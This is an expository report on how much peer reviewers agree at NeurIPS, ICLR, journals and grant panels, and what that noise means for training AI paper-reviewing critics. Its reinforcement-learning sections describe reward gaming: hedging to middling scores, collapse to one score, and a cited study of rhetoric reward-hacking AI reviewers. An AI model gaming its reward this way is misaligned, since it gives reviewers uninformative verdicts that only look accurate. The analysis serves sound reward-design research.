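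In 48% of the answers, the respondent said the paper was borderline. In another 45%, they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. People rarely change their minds after making a decision, which may explain why so few sided with the other committee. The respondents may also have been the more diligent area chairs, whose decisions were better.

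Area chairs marked recommendations that might move up or down, and these marks also suggest that many cases were borderline. If we count two decisions as consistent whenever such a move would make them match, the split rate drops from 23.0% to 16.0%. The marks are a little unreliable because some area chairs changed a decision and forgot to update them.

The survey comments describe two other sources of disagreement. Sometimes reviewers differed over how valuable a contribution was or how much a limitation mattered. In other cases, one committee found a significant problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work. Beygelzimer and colleagues do not say how many such cases there were, but the number of papers rejected for a "fatal flaw" gives some idea of how common the worst errors were. NeurIPS accepted a duplicated paper if either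 committee wanted it, unless the other had found such a flaw, meaning an error in a major result that the authors could not easily fix. It rejected four of the split papers for this reason, and the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal in two more. Errors this serious therefore explain very few of the splits, although lesser flaws may explain many more.

A missed flaw harms training more than a borderline decision does. Suppose one committee notices that the reading-app study should have treated schools as the units and rejects the paper, while the other misses the error and accepts it. If only the second committee had reviewed the paper, a critic trained on its decision would receive a higher reward for accepting the paper than for rejecting it because of the error. If the paper were borderline instead, the critic would learn nothing false about the study from either label.

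Keeping only papers on which the reviewers were unanimous would not always exclude the doubtful cases. Beygelzimer and colleagues found 24 papers on which each committee was unanimous but the two committees reached opposite decisions. In an ordinary year, only one of those committees would have existed, and its decision would have looked secure. Even when two committees reach the same decision, they may have different reasons. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), a reanalysis of accepted papers from the 2021 experiment, reports that the two committees mostly raised different points.

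Some authors may have made the committees disagree more. The organisers had asked them to answer both sets of reviews independently, but a few admitted that they would write a detailed response only for the copy with the higher scores. For 50 papers, the authors commented only on that copy. These papers can explain very few of the splits, because NeurIPS accepted nearly every paper on which the committees split but only two of these 50.

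Less obvious favouritism is harder to rule out. Each committee accepted 22.7% of the duplicated papers on average, compared with 25.8% of papers outside the experiment, and half-hearted responses could be one reason. But the committees already disagreed before any author had replied. Their average scores had a correlation of 0.575 initially and 0.586 at the end.

### Evidence since 2021

According to Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, only NeurIPS has directly measured how often two committees disagree about the same paper. Huang estimates what a similar experiment would have found at ICLR, using public data on 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025. The method separates differences in paper quality from differences between reviewers, models how scores turn into decisions, and simulates two committees for each paper. The two committees would disagree on an estimated 20–25% of papers.

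Huang also checked the method against the NeurIPS 2021 papers that had received a decision. With four reviewers per paper, it predicted disagreement on 21.9%, significantly below the actual 26.6%. Adding randomness to the decision itself raised the prediction to 25.7%. The ICLR estimates may therefore be somewhat low, because area chairs can decide differently even when scores are similar.

Reviewer disagreement at ICLR shows no clear trend. With the number of simulated reviewers held at two, Huang's estimate of disagreement rises by 0.62 percentage points a year. When the analysis includes withdrawn papers, the rise shrinks to 0.21 points, too little to distinguish from no change.

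Individual reviewers' scores are even less consistent than committee averages. A common measure of consistency is the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between papers rather than between reviewers. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, calculated a single-reviewer ICC of 0.327 for 8,655 ICLR 2025 submissions. About two-thirds of the variation therefore came from differences between reviewers of the same paper, including harshness, taste and mistakes.

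Averaging helps, because reviewers' separate errors partly cancel. If one reviewer's score has reliability $R$, the average of $k$ independent reviewers has reliability

$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R}$$

ICLR 2025 papers had 4.05 reviewers on average, which gives a reliability of 0.663. By the same formula, a paper would need seven reviewers to exceed 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability. Three reviewers would give 0.59, about the same as the correlation between the NeurIPS committees' final scores in 2021.

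Neither the ICC nor this formula can detect a shared bias. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both accept papers based on the number of references, which would make their decisions perfectly consistent but not correct.

Huang and Zhou also compared one human reviewer's score with the average of the others on the same paper and found a rank correlation of 0.445. When they turned the scores into accept-or-reject decisions, with 6 as the lowest passing score, kappa was 0.341. This is almost the same as the NeurIPS figure, but the comparison is different because it is between one person and a group, and it leaves out the discussion and the area chair.

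*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) covers a wider range of venues, with 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. Separate reviewers put two papers from the same conference in the same order 61.0% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The two papers usually had different reviewers, so a strict reviewer on one and a lenient reviewer on the other could reverse the order. Reviewers would probably agree more often if they each read both papers.

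### Journals and grant panels

Agreement is also weak outside machine learning and outside conferences that are short of reviewers. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average ICC was 0.34, close to the ICLR figure. Some of the studies reported kappa instead, and their average was 0.17. Bornmann and colleagues found no significant difference in agreement between disciplines or decades, or between journals that hid authors' names and those that did not.

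The true level of agreement at journals may be lower still. Larger studies tended to report less agreement, and Bornmann and colleagues suspect that small studies were published mainly when they found high agreement. When Bornmann and colleagues gave large studies more weight, by assuming one underlying level of agreement for all journals, the average ICC fell to 0.23.

Some researchers argue that the usual measures understate how much reviewers agree. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, a study of a German medical journal, used a different version of kappa and found substantial agreement about acceptance, but not about rejection. Most reviewers there recommended revision, and when one answer is that common, ordinary kappa can be low even though reviewers usually give the same answer.

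Raw agreement and kappa can differ widely, as ethics flags at NeurIPS show. In the 2021 experiment, one committee flagged 23 papers for an ethics review and the other flagged 22, with only three in common. The committees made the same choice for about 96% of the papers, but kappa is only about 0.11. Raw agreement might suit an editor who wants to know how often reviewers disagree, but kappa is more useful to a developer, because a critic can match the common answer without learning to tell one paper from another.

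The ICC has a similar problem when all the submissions are about equally good. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) studied 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian research funders. At the Foundation Dam, scores differed from an application's average by only 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, the smallest difference of the four. Yet it also had the lowest ICC for a single reviewer, 0.18. Its scores covered such a narrow range that even small disagreements could change the order of the applications.

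This may also help explain why *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of a European research funding scheme, found unusually close agreement between reviewers, both in their independent assessments and after they met to settle a score. The study suggests that the high quality of the proposals and strong competition for funding may be part of the reason. If nearly every proposal is good, reviewers can give similar scores without agreeing on which one is best.

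Across the four Norwegian funders, the ICC ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 for a single reviewer and from 0.50 to 0.65 for the average score from an application's usual number of reviewers. Hesselberg and colleagues put each reviewer's scores on a common scale to correct for harshness and leniency, but this reduced the average disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement depended on the particular combination of reviewer and application.

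Contrary to their expectations, Hesselberg and colleagues found that external experts, whom funders choose for their knowledge of a topic, disagreed more than general panel members, by about 15% of the average. Experts may notice more issues on which informed people can differ, or they may receive the most complicated applications. More thorough reviews went with slightly less disagreement, by about 6% of the average. Choosing better specialists for a panel to train a critic may therefore not produce more consistent grades.

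Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) found even less agreement in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. They found no agreement among reviewers about the quality of the same application, in either the scores or the written critiques. The outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research.

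In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), members of a panel agreed more with one another after discussion, but not with other panels that had discussed the same applications. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.08 for individual reviewers before discussion. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between panels.

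Discussion at NeurIPS seems to have had just as little effect on agreement between committees, since the correlation between their scores rose only slightly from initial to final. If reviewers settle their differences before giving their final scores, those scores can look more reliable than they are. Researchers who recruit a panel can avoid this by collecting each expert's grades before any discussion.

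### Would more careful reviewers agree?

Reviewers are often short of time, and some know little about the topic, but co-authors also disagree about papers they wrote themselves. Beygelzimer and colleagues summarise a companion survey that asked NeurIPS 2021 authors to rank their own submissions by scientific contribution. Co-authors who had written several papers together disagreed on which of two made the larger contribution about a third of the time, compared with the half expected by chance.

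Authors were optimistic about their own papers. Their median estimate of a paper's chance of acceptance was about 70%, when the true rate was about 26%. But general optimism does not explain why two co-authors would rank the same papers differently. One may care more about a clever proof and the other about a result that people can use. The papers may also be close in quality, since the same people wrote them. Beygelzimer and colleagues take this disagreement as a sign that it may be impossible to rank research objectively.

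When NeurIPS accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected one higher about a third of the time.

There is some evidence that reviewers don't agree especially well on whether a study's methods are sound, even though this seems less a matter of taste than the study's importance. In *Structured peer review*, a pilot at 23 Elsevier journals, reviewers answered a fixed set of questions. Across 107 manuscripts, and counting partial matches, agreement was highest on the manuscript's flow and structure, at 72%, but only 53% on whether the data supported the conclusions and 52% on whether the statistical analysis was appropriate and well described. These percentages are not adjusted for chance agreement, and the statistics question combines the quality of the analysis with the quality of its description. Even so, the reviewers agreed least on the kind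 of question that item 2 in the reading-app review raises.

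## What limit does reviewer disagreement put on a critic?

A critic cannot agree perfectly with reviewers who disagree with one another. Its maximum agreement depends on how much of a score comes from the paper and how much from the reviewer. Cortes and Lawrence estimated this split for NeurIPS 2014, using about 6,000 scores from 1,474 reviewers.

### Splitting a score into parts

Cortes and Lawrence treated the score that reviewer $j$ gives paper $i$ as a sum of three parts:

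$$y_{ij} = f_i + o_j + e_{ij}$$

| Part | Meaning | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_i$ | What all reviewers of the paper have in common | 1.28 | 45.9% |
| $o_j$ | The reviewer's general leniency or harshness | 0.24 | 8.6% |
| $e_{ij}$ | The reviewer's personal opinion of this paper | 1.27 | 45.5% |

Personal opinion has a variance of 1.27, so it typically moves a score by $\sqrt{1.27}$, or about 1.1 points on the ten-point scale, while a reviewer's offset typically moves it by half a point. Cortes and Lawrence call $f$ the paper's objective quality, but $f$ also includes any error that most reviewers share, which averaging cannot remove.

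A programme chair knows who wrote each review, and can estimate the offsets and subtract them. The reliability of one review is then

$$R = \frac{1.28}{1.28 + 1.27} \approx 0.50$$

This is also the expected correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same paper. The scores have only $f$ in common, so their covariance is 1.28, and dividing that by the variance of one score, 2.55, gives the correlation. Public review records rarely identify reviewers, so an outside developer usually has to leave the offsets in the scores. That lowers the reliability to $1.28/2.79$, or 0.46.

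### Averaging and the noise ceiling

Averaging the scores of $k$ reviewers leaves $f$ as it is. If their personal opinions are independent, it also divides the variance of those opinions by $k$. Writing $V_f$ and $V_e$ for the two variances, the reliability of the average is

$$R_k = \frac{V_f}{V_f + V_e/k} = \frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R}$$

The second form comes from multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by $k$ and dividing both by $V_f + V_e$. It is the Spearman–Brown formula, which the previous section used to estimate how many reviewers a paper needs.

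Now imagine a perfect critic that gives every paper exactly $f$. Its covariance with the average human score is $V_f$, so the correlation is

$$\frac{V_f}{\sqrt{V_f}\,\sqrt{V_f + V_e/k}} = \sqrt{R_k}$$

This is the *noise ceiling*. No critic that sees only the paper can be expected to do better, because it can't tell from the paper whether the reviewers happened to be generous. If an imperfect critic's scores correlate with $f$ at $c$, they correlate with the average human score at $c\sqrt{R_k}$.

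The ICLR 2025 reliabilities from the previous section were 0.327 for one reviewer and 0.663 for a paper's average score, which puts the ceiling at about 0.81 (Huang and Zhou give 0.815, presumably from unrounded figures). The same formulas predict a correlation of about 0.44 between one reviewer and the average of the others, close to the observed 0.445. This match is some evidence for the averaging formula, but it does not show that the reviewers' errors were independent, because all these numbers come from the same scores.

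The ceiling also depends on which papers are in the test. Huang and Zhou drew a sample of 232 papers spread almost evenly over the scale. This raised the ceiling to 0.951, because the papers differed more from one another while reviewers presumably disagreed about each one as much as before. GPT-4o-mini, which read only titles and abstracts, had a rank correlation of 0.42 with human scores on this sample but only 0.20 on all 11,513 scored submissions. ReviewRL's correlation of 0.63 came from a similarly spread-out test set, so its ceiling is probably above 0.9.

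### Testing the model on two committees

The 2014 experiment allows a harder test, because two separate committees scored the same papers. Their average scores had a correlation of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065. Cortes and Lawrence compare this with the 0.50 from their model and call the two consistent. However, 0.50 applies to single reviewers, and each committee's score was an average of at least three. For averages of three, the model predicts

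$$\frac{3 \times 0.50}{1 + 2 \times 0.50} = 0.75$$

The observed correlation is about three standard errors lower. A correlation of 0.55 between averages of three reviewers implies a reliability of only 0.29 for each reviewer.

This may be because discussion brought each committee's reviewers closer together, though this is a conjecture. They would then share a committee view as well as $f$, and the model's estimate of paper quality would include that view.

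Some indirect evidence supports this. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) notes that reviewers typically update their scores during discussion and reach a consensus. It reports a correlation of 0.18 between pairs of ICLR 2026 reviewers before the authors responded. The 0.327 for ICLR 2025 comes from the public record, which normally shows final scores, but the two conferences may differ in other ways. Discussion in the NIH panels in the previous section also increased agreement within each panel but not between panels. Area chairs could produce the same pattern without discussion if they chose reviewers with similar tastes.

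If a committee view is the reason, we can estimate its size. The average of three scores has a variance of $1.28 + 1.27/3 = 1.70$. With a correlation of 0.55, the two committees share only $0.55 \times 1.70 = 0.94$ of that variance. The other 0.34 of the 1.28 attributed to paper quality, about a quarter, would then come from the committee's view.

Cortes and Lawrence's simulation also overestimated agreement, predicting that a second committee would accept just over 60% of the papers the first one accepted, when the real figure was about half. The gap could be chance because so few papers were accepted, but Cortes and Lawrence suspect the prediction was too high because the simulation left out discussion.

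Whatever the explanation, the correlation between two committees' averages is a direct estimate of the reliability of one committee's average. The ceiling for NeurIPS 2014 was therefore about $\sqrt{0.55} = 0.74$, not $\sqrt{0.75} = 0.87$. In 2021, the committees' final scores had a correlation of 0.586, so the ceiling was about 0.77. The true ceiling for ICLR is below 0.81 if its reviewers influence one another too.

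### Learning from noisy scores

Reviewer disagreement limits how well a critic can score on a test against those reviewers. A critic trained on unreliable reviewers may still become more reliable than they are.

Suppose that analysing pupils as independent, when whole schools received the app, lowers a paper's $f$ by one point on average. One review provides almost no information about this penalty, because scores typically vary by 1.7 points for other reasons. But if a developer has 400 papers with the error and 400 otherwise similar papers without it, each with one review, the difference between the two average scores has a standard error of only about 0.12. This makes the penalty easy to detect, even though two reviewers of the same paper may disagree badly.

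*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) cites a real case in which models outscored humans, 67% to 57%, on a task with low human agreement. Such results call for caution because, according to the paper, very uncertain labels keep everyone's accuracy low and may leave a test unable to distinguish an expert from a non-expert.

Noise still harms training. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) summarises research showing that even a modest share of wrong labels can bias a model's estimates and make it less accurate on new cases. More data can make up for independent errors, and spreading the reviews over many papers helps. If the 800 reviews in the example covered only 200 papers, with four reviews each, the standard error would rise from 0.12 to 0.18. Several reviews per paper are more useful for testing a critic, because they raise the ceiling. A team that pays for its own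 expert judgments might therefore collect single reviews of many training papers and several reviews of each test paper.

A good critic should also agree with a reviewer more than a second reviewer does. At ICLR 2025, the scores of two reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of about 0.33. A perfect critic would reach $\sqrt{0.327}$, or about 0.57, with either reviewer, because it would not add a personal opinion as a second reviewer does. A critic that reaches only 0.33 is as good as one more reviewer. Its scores have a correlation of 0.57 with $f$, so they account for about a third of the variation in $f$.

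### Models that beat the human baseline

Several comparisons of models with human reviewers are now available. Jiang and Ng, in *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*, describe an automated reviewer that gives authors quick comments on their work. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports that tool's agreement with ICLR 2025 reviewers and tests twenty models on ICLR 2027 submissions. The ceilings below are estimates from the human correlations, using the formulas above.

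| Compared with | Another human | Models | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ICLR 2025 reviewer (Jiang and Ng) | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| One ICLR 2026 reviewer (*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*) | 0.18 | GPT-5.1: 0.26; Claude Sonnet 4.5: 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Average of two ICLR 2027 reviewers (*Same Papers, Different Verdicts*) | 0.25 | 0.13 to 0.53, median 0.35 | 0.57 |

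Jiang and Ng's system does about as well as one more reviewer, which is well below the limit. The results for the ICLR 2026 models are less certain because the models were tested on only 60 papers, where the human correlation was 0.14. The strongest results are from ICLR 2027, where sixteen of the twenty models agreed with the two reviewers better than a third reviewer did, and the best came close to the estimated limit.

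Some of this agreement may come from the reviewers' own use of AI. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger et al., 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 53% of reviewers reported using AI during peer review. If many reviewers take advice from language models, they come to share some of the models' preferences, and a critic with the same preferences can score well because of them.

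Models' scores also depend on things that human reviewers' scores don't. In the ICLR 2026 sample, the scores from GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a correlation of 0.49. If they agreed only because both tracked $f$, their correlation with a human reviewer should be about $\sqrt{0.49 \times 0.18} = 0.30$, but it was 0.15. Averaging the two models' scores would keep whatever they have in common besides $f$.

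### When a constant guess looks human

Some tests measure the distance between scores instead of their correlation, and a model can beat the human baseline on these without recognising good papers. If one reviewer's scores have variance $V$, the average squared distance between two reviewers of the same paper is $2V(1-R)$. A critic that gives every paper the overall average score has an average squared distance of $V$ from a reviewer, which is smaller whenever $R$ is below 0.5, as it is in all the ICLR data above.

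In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) set aside one human reviewer for each of 504 ICLR 2026 papers, then measured how far that reviewer and several models were from the average of the remaining reviewers. A score of 1 means no distance, and 0 means opposite ends of the scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.882, the human reviewers 0.835, GPT-5.5 0.811 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.791.

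A critic that always guessed the average rating would probably have scored about as well as Claude, which scored 0.882. In Fichtl and colleagues' sample of 50 ICLR 2026 papers, human ratings averaged 4.3 with a standard deviation of 1.9. A rough calculation from that spread gives 0.88 or 0.89 for the constant guess. The same calculation gives 0.83 or 0.84 for a human reviewer, close to the human reviewers' actual score. Claude was doing more than guessing, though its score of 0.882 alone does not show this. It gave a randomly chosen accepted paper a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. (This figure is the *AUC*, which is 50% for guessing.)

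*DeepInstructor* (2026) draws a more favourable conclusion about human agreement from a similar measure. Across 112,001 pairs of reviewers, the rank correlation was only 0.18, but 80% of pairs were within two points of each other, an agreement the paper argues correlation misses. However, when most ratings are close to the middle, two reviewers can easily be within two points without agreeing on which papers are better.

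A model can also rank papers well but score them too high or too low overall. GPT-5's scores in Fichtl and colleagues' sample had a correlation of 0.62 with the average human scores, but they averaged 6.8, 2.5 points too high. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), a stricter prompt made a Gemini model harsher and cut its average error on 120 ICLR papers from 2.93 to 1.85 points. The model was barely better at telling papers apart, as its rank correlation with human scores rose only from 0.448 to 0.464. A developer who wants to know whether a critic has learned to judge papers should report both its average error and its correlation with human scores, with a constant guess for comparison.

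### The AI Scientist's automated reviewer

The best-known claim that a critic matches human reviewers comes from Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*. Their system, The AI Scientist, generates research ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. To grade the papers, they built an automated reviewer from OpenAI's o4-mini. The model writes five separate reviews under the NeurIPS guidelines, then acts as an area chair and makes a decision based on all five.

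Lu and colleagues compared the AI reviewer's decisions with real ones at ICLR. They used the two committees in the NeurIPS 2021 experiment as a human baseline. Their main measure was *balanced accuracy*, the average of the percentage of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the percentage of rejected papers that it rejects. Guessing gives about 50%.

| | Human committees, NeurIPS 2021 | Automated reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | Automated reviewer, ICLR 2025 |
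|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Rejected papers that it would accept | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Accepted papers that it would reject | 52% | 17% | 17% |
| Plain accuracy | 73% | 65% | 63% |
| F1 score | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The 2025 papers are the cleaner test because o4-mini could not have seen their decisions in training. Taken at face value, the automated reviewer's balanced accuracy of 66% means that it predicts a committee's decision about as well as a second committee would. That would be a good result but not the best possible, since a perfect judge of $f$ would agree with a committee more often than a second committee does.

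The two kinds of reviewer make opposite errors, though. Each committee missed about half of the papers the other accepted, while the automated reviewer would have accepted about half of the rejected papers. These error rates imply that it would have accepted about two-thirds of the 2025 sample, of which ICLR accepted 44%. A stricter threshold might correct this, but the system as tested would be a poor filter for weak papers.

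The higher F1 score is weak evidence that the automated reviewer beats humans. F1 combines the share of accepted papers that a reviewer recommends with the share of its recommendations that were accepted, and it tends to rise when a larger share of the sample was accepted. Recommending every paper in the 2025 sample would give an F1 of about 0.61, well above the human score of 0.49.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison "is not exact", because the papers came from different conferences. But Sakana AI, the company that led the project, suggests in its announcement that the reviewer is "as reliable as human reviewers at providing review scores". The published comparison is about accept-or-reject decisions, so it does not establish this for scores.

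Newer models may be better at predicting decisions. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* tested several on ICLR 2026 papers, asking for both a rating and a percentile. GPT-6 Astra's AUC was 0.51 with ratings, no better than guessing, and 0.72 with percentiles. Gemini 4 Argon's was 0.84 with ratings and 0.92 with percentiles. If ICLR decisions are as noisy as those at NeurIPS 2021, a rough calculation that assumes normally distributed scores suggests that even a perfect judge of $f$ would reach only about 0.86. Argon may have exceeded this by chance or because ICLR decisions are less noisy, but the decisions were already public, so it may also have seen some of them in training. A planned repeat on the ICLR 2027 decisions should help settle this.

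### What noise does during reinforcement learning

Under GRPO, the reward compares every review in a group with the same human average. If that average is too high or too low, the error affects the whole group.

Suppose that the reading-app paper has an $f$ of 4, but its reviewers happen to be generous and their average is 5. The critic writes four reviews, with scores of 3, 4, 5 and 6. The table gives the GRPO advantages under ReviewRL's score formula with $\sigma = 1$:

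| Score in the review | Advantage if the human average is 4 | Advantage if the human average is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.06 | −1.47 |
| 4 | 1.35 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 1.35 |
| 6 | −1.47 | 0.06 |

The generous reviewers make the critic more likely to overrate this paper. Writing 64 reviews instead of four would not help, because the reward would still compare every one with 5. Subtracting the group average, as GRPO does, doesn't help either, because the error changes which review gets the highest reward, and subtraction would only cancel a bonus that every review received equally.

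Only other papers can correct the error. If harsh reviewers give a similar paper an average of 3, training on that paper pushes the critic the other way, and over thousands of papers the errors largely cancel. Training on the same papers again only repeats their errors.

Uncertainty about the reviewers also makes middling scores safe. Suppose that the critic has noticed that the reading-app study should have treated schools as the units. If the reviewers notice this too, their average will be 3, and if they miss it, it will be 7. Both are equally likely, and the critic cannot tell which will happen. The table shows what it can expect from each score:

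| Critic's score | Average squared error | Average reward, $1 - \lvert\hat{s}-\bar{s}\rvert/9$ | ReviewRL's formula, $\sigma = 1$ | ReviewRL's formula, $\sigma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| 7 | 8 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

A reward based on squared error and ReviewRL's formula with $\sigma = 2$ both favour a 5, although no committee would give the paper that average. The straight-line reward is the same for a 3, a 5 or a 7, and the narrow version of ReviewRL's formula favours a 3 or a 7. A developer could therefore discourage hedging by making the reward fall quickly with distance from the actual average. This helps less in practice, because most papers' average scores are near the middle.

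A critic that cannot predict its reviewers can reasonably be somewhat cautious, but giving nearly every paper the same score is a problem, as ReviewRL did before its developers added fine-tuning and rebalanced the data. If all the reviews in a group give a 5, they all get the same score reward, so the critic learns nothing about the paper from that part of the reward.

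## Do reviewers' verdicts track errors and lasting value?

A critic that reached the noise ceiling would predict reviewers' verdicts very well, but it would judge research well only if the reviewers did. Kappa and the ICC measure *reliability*, which is how consistently reviewers judge the same paper. *Validity* is whether their judgments measure what they are supposed to measure, such as a paper's soundness or its value to later researchers.

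### Consistent and wrong

Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that judge papers by counting references. The committees would agree perfectly (a kappa of 1), and a critic could match all their decisions by learning to count references too.

Two NeurIPS 2014 committees judged the same 166 papers and disagreed on 43. If every paper had a right decision, one committee must have been wrong about each of those 43, so at least 13% of the 332 decisions were wrong. The true figure could be much higher, because both committees may have been wrong about some of the 123 papers on which they agreed.

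Cortes and Lawrence also point out that inconsistency has an advantage when some errors are unavoidable. If committees make different mistakes, an unusual kind of paper will sometimes get through, whereas it never would if they all made the same mistake.

Researchers have mostly tested the validity of reviewers' verdicts using the later history of the papers or errors they planted themselves, because such a test needs something other than another reviewer's opinion.

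### What became of the 2014 papers

Seven years after the conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how many citations the submissions had received. They used $\log_{10}(1+\text{citations})$ so that a few highly cited papers would not dominate the results. On this scale, a paper with 9 citations scores 1 and a paper with 99 scores 2.

They found all 414 accepted papers. They also searched for the 1,264 rejected ones by title and contact author, and traced 680. Of these, 427 had appeared at other venues, and the rest were available only as preprints or other online copies.

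| Reviewers' judgment | Papers | Correlation with citations (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality score | 414 accepted | 0.051 ± 0.049 |
| Impact score | 414 accepted | 0.16 ± 0.049 |
| Confidence | 414 accepted | 0.25 ± 0.048 |
| Quality score | 680 rejected | 0.22 ± 0.038 |

The quality score had no detectable relationship with citations among accepted papers and a weak one among rejected papers. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were better at identifying weak papers than strong ones. Reviewers missed some strong papers, including a rejected one that went on to collect more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

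When Cortes and Lawrence combined accepted and rejected papers, the correlation looked much stronger. But accepted papers came out earlier and got attention from the conference, so acceptance itself probably raised their citation counts. This is why they analysed the two groups separately.

Analyzing accepted and rejected papers separately creates another problem. Accepted papers mostly have high scores, and a narrow range of scores lowers any correlation. As a rough calculation, if scores followed a normal distribution and NeurIPS accepted the top quarter, the spread of scores among accepted papers would be about half that of all submissions, compared with almost three-quarters for rejected papers. If each extra point were also associated with the same increase in log-citations in both groups, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would correspond to about 0.15 among accepted ones.

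The actual figure was 0.05, so the narrow range explains a little under half of the gap between the two groups. The rest is about 1.8 standard errors, which is small enough to be chance.

Area chairs may have lowered the correlation further by choosing well among low-scoring papers. When they accept a paper with poor scores, they have often seen merit that the scores miss, and if they are right, the paper is better than its scores suggest. I am therefore cautious about the claim that reviewers recognise weak papers better than strong ones. The data better support the more modest conclusion that, among accepted papers, a high score did little to predict influence.

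Citations are also an imperfect measure of merit, because they partly reflect attention. Cortes and Lawrence note that citation counts leave out a paper's use in industry and public policy. NeurIPS had asked reviewers to judge quality separately from impact. Its instructions mentioned technically strong papers that would lead to little further work, and flawed papers that might open new directions. If the reading app became popular, researchers might cite the flawed study hundreds of times, sometimes to criticise it. A reviewer's low score for its statistics would then fail to predict its citations, even though the reviewer had correctly identified the error.

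Reviewers rated impact as either potentially major or probably minor. These ratings predicted citations slightly better than the quality score did, but the correlation between the two committees' impact scores was only 0.27.

The best predictor of citations was the reviewers' confidence in their own reviews. Confidence correlated at 0.39 between committees, so it depends partly on the paper. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and also attracts citations. A developer who gives confident ratings more weight may be giving more weight to clearly written papers, whether or not they are sound.

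### Errors planted in manuscripts

Some medical researchers have tested whether reviewers notice errors, which citation counts cannot show. They inserted errors into manuscripts and counted how many the reviewers reported. In 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper, and no reviewer found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*.

*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports a larger experiment, a randomised trial with reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. About 600 reviewers agreed to take part. The researchers took three published papers, each describing a randomised trial of a way to organise clinical work, disguised where they came from, and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each.

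All the reviewers assessed the first paper. One group then attended a day of training, another received a self-study package, and a control group received neither. The second paper followed two to three months later, and the third about six months after that. Two researchers counted the major errors reported in each review without knowing the reviewer's group.

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. A typical reviewer therefore missed about 70% of them. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper, so these averages are well supported.

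Their verdicts were much better. The papers were so poor that rejection was the most appropriate recommendation, and most reviewers made it. These are the results for the second paper:

| Group | Major errors found, out of nine | Recommended rejection |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 76% |
| One-day workshop | 2.96 | 84% |
| Self-study package | 3.14 | 92% |

One serious error is enough to justify rejecting a paper. Training a critic on these verdicts would correctly teach it to reject the papers, but training it on the text of the reviews would show it only two or three of the nine reasons to reject them.

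Rewarding a critic for similarity to a reference review could discourage it from finding errors that the review missed. Suppose a paper has nine errors and the reference review lists three of them. Suppose also that the reward is twice the number of shared criticisms divided by the total number of criticisms in the two reviews. A critic that lists the same three errors gets $6/6 = 1$, while one that lists all nine gets $6/12 = 0.5$.

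The errors that reviewers noticed seem to have influenced their verdicts. The error they detected most often was biased randomisation, a way of assigning patients to treatments that makes the groups differ from the start. For each of the three papers, more than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported this error, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Some of this difference may arise because reviewers who have already decided to reject a paper have more reason to list its faults.

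Schroter and colleagues discuss several reasons why the trial may not reflect ordinary reviewing. Some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had enough to reject the paper, which would make the averages too low. The reviewers also knew they were in a study, so they may have made more or less effort than usual. A few discovered that the manuscripts came from published articles. Some of them assumed the work must be good, while others realised someone had tampered with it and searched harder. The results are also over twenty years old and concern clinical trials, so the exact percentages may not apply to machine learning.

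### Would more reviewers or better training help?

Several reviewers together will find more errors than one. If each had an independent 30% chance of noticing each error, three reviewers would together find about 66% of the errors. A developer who combines all the reviews of a paper into one reference list should therefore miss fewer errors than one who uses a single review.

However, Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are especially likely to miss errors about a study's context. If only 5% of reviewers notice a particular error, three independent reviewers will all miss it 86% of the time.

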